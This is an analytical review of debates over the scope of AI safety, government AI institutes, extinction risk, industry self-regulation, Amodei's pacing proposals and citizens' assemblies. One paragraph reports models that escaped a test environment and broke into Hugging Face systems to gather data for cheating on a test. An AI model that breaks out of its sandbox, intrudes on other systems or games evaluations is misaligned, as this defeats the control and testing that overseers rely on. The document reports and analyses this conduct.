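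The narrow meaning also appears in company policy. According to Silva and Oduro, AI developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold at which discrimination would require action. The two exceptions they note are NVIDIA's framework, which refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Other companies may deal with discrimination under separate policies, but their commitments to hold back dangerous models are in the safety frameworks.

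Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025, for offering mostly technical remedies. The report covers bias, job losses, privacy and environmental damage as well as loss of control, but its chapter on managing these risks is mainly about technical methods. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system, including its managers and operators. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies the same idea to AI and argues that calling a component safe means little without a context of use. These critics see the focus on technical methods as the main fault, which adding more harms to the list would not fix.

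In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two fields are. They sorted 6,442 conference papers by vocabulary: 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They then labelled the authors in the same way and found that in 83.1% of collaborations, both authors had the same label.

That number probably exaggerates the split. Two people count as collaborators only if they have written a paper together, and a joint paper that uses only safety terms makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, which suggests that the two communities are not isolated from each other.

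Roytburg and Miller also warn that the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship works in AI research generally rather than from the division between the two fields.

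Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics is rare in the literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers from the two fields on how they treated the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, 59 papers as trying to connect the fields and only 32 as confrontational. The disengaged papers are mostly ones that never mention the other field, which need not mean contempt. The study also found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so they have plenty to work on together, whatever they call the work.

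### The British and American institutes

Governments had to decide how much "AI safety" should cover when they set the remits of new institutes. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the government said it would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. Nelson was right that Britain had chosen a technical method, testing advanced models, but she understated the range of harms the institute would examine.

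The American institute began the same month within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its mandate extended from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti. The advisory committee whose discussion he had reported told the institute to treat safety as "an expansive field" that covered society as well as engineering, according to a July 2024 summary by Data & Society.

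In September 2024 Nelson helped to moderate a meeting at which academics and civil society groups advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute's leaders and staff. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records that participants wanted the safety institute to cover harms from current systems, such as biased language models and failures in the water supply, and to test AI where people use it. One participant said that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model itself.

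The institute had little money for any of this. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked at the institute full time from April to January, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the staff was always very small and that the government paid nothing for him because he was on loan from Stanford. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the initial budget at $10 million. It also reports that the institute's first joint evaluations with Britain, in late 2024, were of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A small institute tends to start with what it can easily measure, so a broad remit may change less than either side of the dispute expected.

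Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, especially crime and threats to national security, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Longterm Wiki, its focus shifted towards innovation and competitiveness after the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, the institute's director left and NIST laid off 73 staff. The Commerce Department kept the centre's work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

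These decisions give some support to people who had feared politicisation, since Britain explicitly dropped bias while both governments kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks. But a narrower definition probably would not have changed much. An administration that disliked work on bias could have cut it under any name, and the American government stopped using the word "safety" even for the risks it continued to study. Nelson's side can also point out that ministers and officials made these decisions, and that the people exposed to the neglected harms had little say.

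The American institute may have lost relationships with researchers as well as some of its remit. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) studied the institute's consortium, which brought in more than 290 outside organisations, and another project that connects researchers with policymakers. They concluded that explaining sociotechnical research simply is not enough to get it into policy, which also depends on relationships between researchers and officials. Such relationships are hard to maintain when staff leave. Some may have survived, since Samuel Curtis, who is listed first on the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, now gives the renamed centre as his affiliation, though one researcher's job is weak evidence of what the centre will study.

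## Extinction risk, company power and public choice since 2023

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began asking for limits on their own work. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation in a second essay, and leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own appeals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks between the two essays.

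### Whether extinction risk can wait

Lazar and his co-authors argued in May 2023 that if runaway AI still needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee, the harms already under way were more urgent. But how soon the advance arrives matters less than how quickly the danger follows it. Suppose a government needs five years to pass a law, hire inspectors and learn how to examine an advanced model. If it waits for the advance before it starts, it will be ready in time only if the danger comes at least five years after the advance. Governments would also have no warning of an advance that nobody can foresee, which is a reason to begin early.

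This argument does not establish how much to spend. A large enough disaster can seem to justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster is. Early precautions can also address the wrong problem, so the argument is strongest for flexible measures, such as a legal power to inspect.

The premise that runaway AI is far off has also weakened. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, in 2026. This makes confident claims about what AI cannot do harder to defend, although skill at mathematics is different from a tendency to escape human control.

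In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, the slides for a talk that MINT Lab dates to 30 September 2026, Lazar writes that "AGI might kill us all" and tells his audience not to play this down just because it sounds like science fiction. He thinks the most capable systems can already do a significant share of computer-based work, and that AGI, judged by what it can do, is very close. He adds that autonomous superintelligence may be beyond current designs, "but don't bet against it". Lazar was already lecturing on catastrophic AI risk in early 2024.

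His main concerns have changed less. On one slide he asks, "What if AGI doesn't kill us all?", and most of the work he describes is about preserving liberal democracy if it doesn't. He still treats whether to build AGI at all as the first big question of governance. He also says that the governance side of preventing extinction is mostly a matter of implementation and political will, which is close to the editorial's view that institutions determine how dangerous AI is.

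However, the slides give technical work a bigger role than the editorial's abstract did. Lazar says that a safe superintelligence would have to understand and follow the moral reasons that apply to it, and his lab hopes to train models to do this. If he is right, good institutions could stop a company from building an unsafe superintelligence, but making a superintelligence safe would require a technical advance in the model.

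An incident in the summer of 2026 gave both sides evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to collect data that would help them cheat on a test. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object that early accounts focused on the models and neglected the people responsible for them. An independent investigation described several human design decisions that contributed to the incident, and OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. These findings support the editorial's emphasis on organisations. But the incident also counts against postponing the problem of control, because models were already acting outside the limits their developers had set.

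Domino and Weedon also argue that talk of extinction sidelines rights and accountability. They are probably right about the headlines that September, but policy did not entirely follow them. During the same weeks, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was opening an industry-wide investigation into AI's potential harms to consumers (Austin 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*).

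In a talk on 22 October, Nelson instead approached the subject through technology manifestos, which she had spent 18 months reading. In the transcript, which Hendrix and Tucker (2026) published as *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, she says the question now is who gets to build futures. She began with a manifesto from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch. In it, the firm laments the absence of the nuclear-powered cars and commercial space flights that people expected in the 1950s and 1960s, and blames a loss of nerve. An investor who explains the past this way is also making a case for funding bold founders. Predictions of catastrophe can also serve the people who make them, but the predictions may still be true.

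### Sincere warnings and large firms

After Amodei's November essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accused him of "regulatory capture". This happens when an industry gains enough influence over regulation to make it serve the industry. Sacks argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs of such rules but start-ups can't. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) had already blamed fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

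In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that the warnings are a business strategy. He points out that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some of those giving warnings have also risked a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

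In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) accuses industry insiders and political groups of promoting the story of a corporate plot because they want AI left unregulated. He accepts that well-funded groups also campaign about AI risk and deserve scepticism.

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

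The previous year's round of the survey produced similar results, though they varied with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave each participant one of three versions of the question. Between 41.2% and 51.4% put the chance above 10%, depending on the version. On one version the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. All three versions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the figures do not estimate the risk of extinction alone.

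The surveys are good evidence that concern is common outside the companies. They give less support to Alexander's stronger claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, because that requires comparing the two groups. But together with what Amodei was saying in 2013, the surveys make a deliberate plot look unlikely.

Sacks's objection does not depend on a plot, because a rule that cost every firm the same amount would help larger companies whatever their executives believed. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

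Amodei's proposals would exempt that start-up, since they apply only to companies at or near the frontier of AI capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute whether this spares them, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But exemptions do little for a firm trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would bear the full costs just as it became a serious rival. Sacks's argument is therefore weaker about small companies than about competition at the frontier.

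Companies can also influence which harms the law addresses. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's legislative proposals. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high threshold is defensible for so strong a power, but a model that helped employers discriminate against millions of people or helped a government silence its critics might never reach it. The strongest part of the law would then not reflect Lazar and Nelson's wider idea of safety.

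Some evidence suggests that calling for a slowdown is bad for business. According to Austin, Trump threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

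Buterin worries about a different way that good intentions could concentrate power. He criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same plan as that of people who simply want to dominate. That goes a little too far, because a company that used its lead to improve safety would behave differently from one that used it to gain market share, but outsiders cannot know in advance which a company will do. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush ahead of less careful rivals, but concedes that being in front "also accelerates the field".

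In his slides, Lazar applies a version of this worry to governments too. He writes that reducing the risks of powerful AI creates a reason to centralise authority, which might avert the worst outcomes but badly damage liberal democratic values. In 2023 he mainly doubted the case for the industry's proposed rules, but he now accepts the danger and asks what harm the protection would do. Even people who care only about extinction have reason to worry about capture, because a captured regulator may fail to stop a dangerous model. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had seen little writing on this problem from supporters of regulation.

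### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes them roughly as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
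- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period, which Amodei suggests should last 60 to 90 days, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would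 need to copy it.

Some people who fear superintelligence think this is far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would total between 360 and 540 days. Nobody knows whether safety researchers could achieve enough even in the longer period.

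The plan would give public authorities real powers over the companies, which partly answers Lazar's 2023 complaint about industry leaders who wanted to be both fire-bringers and firefighters. But it covers how fast and under what conditions companies build advanced AI, not whether they should build it. Amodei has already reached a view on that question, calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but the company itself would make that judgement.

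Austin proposes that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The White House accord does badly on all three, because executives and officials agreed it among themselves and it is only "morally binding". She also criticises the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up and funding to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, but unlike that organisation, it does not answer to a government agency. Amodei's legislation would be more accountable if Congress gave a public regulator the final say. Its transparency would depend on how much the evaluators could publish.

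### What the public wants

Austin argues that most Americans would choose more caution than their government has chosen. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

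These large majorities support different things. Some of the 63% may mostly dislike data centres, and a pause "so that safeguards may be instituted", in Austin's summary, sounds temporary. The 86% were willing to accept a slowdown if safety standards caused one, which is a weaker commitment than wanting one. Anthropic's earlier survey, in which only 27% put slowing development among their top three measures, is consistent with both results, because people can approve of a slowdown when a pollster suggests it and still care more about something else.

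A poll also differs from a considered public decision. Respondents answer alone and in a few seconds. They don't have to say how long a pause should last, what they would give up for it or whether it should go ahead if China refused to join. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) adds that AI policy is so complex and changes so quickly that everyday views on it are hard to capture.

A citizens' assembly is meant to deal with some of these problems. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them time to question experts and one another, and ask them to agree on recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed this method for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), less than a month before the editorial appeared. Local examples in the United States now include the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels, according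 to Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) set out a larger plan in three tiers. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", and what it should never do, and produce a draft charter within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the text. The charter would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but campaigners and governments still invoke.

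The words "if anything" allow people to say they don't want the technology, so Lazar's question about a democratic majority could get an answer. The weakness is that the first tier would run on the platforms of the companies whose products are in question. Landemore admits that the result would have limited legitimacy and that AI models can reduce the world's moral diversity when they summarise people's views. She relies on the slower tiers to correct this, but a first draft can be hard to change, and governments might never pay for those tiers. The political scientist Baobao Zhang, in *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, had recommended public funding for assemblies to keep them independent of companies. Publicly funded assemblies would be easier to trust, though they would take longer to arrange.

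### Speed, expertise and foreign rivals

AI can change a great deal in the months a citizens' assembly takes to meet. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies need not handle emergencies, but could set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly, and judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. This division of labour is sensible, though the limits may not fit models released after the assembly sets them.

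Assembly members' lack of expertise is a less serious objection. Specialists are needed to estimate how much a 60-day wait would reduce the risk of losing control, but they aren't trained to judge whether that reduction is worth a delay in new medicines. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* similarly argues that although AI is technical, its uses affect rights, justice and dignity. Choosing which specialists to invite is a harder problem, because the AI researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed so widely about extinction that an organiser could use that choice to tilt an assembly in either direction.

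International competition is the hardest of the three. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Three successive waits of 60 to 90 days would total six to nine months, which could use up much of that lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could continue other work while they waited.

Landemore and Tang argue that the race between the two countries is a "stag hunt". In this game, each player does best if everyone cooperates, but a player who expects the others to stop cooperating should stop first. The invented payoffs below show what one country gains from each outcome.

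| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice if the country thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same, so better information about the rival can change the decision. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and trust would not help. That game is the prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides would need to change the payoffs, through penalties or some other means. Which game describes the real race depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing think a temporary lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang think it is worth less because it might ruin everyone, including the country ahead, but a government that doubts the danger would disagree.

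Even in a stag hunt, each side needs to know what the other is doing. Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They propose an independent global assembly as a witness all sides could believe. Such an assembly might be well placed to judge which risks are acceptable, but its members could not detect a secret training run. To detect one, the two countries would still need inspectors and technical verification that both trusted.
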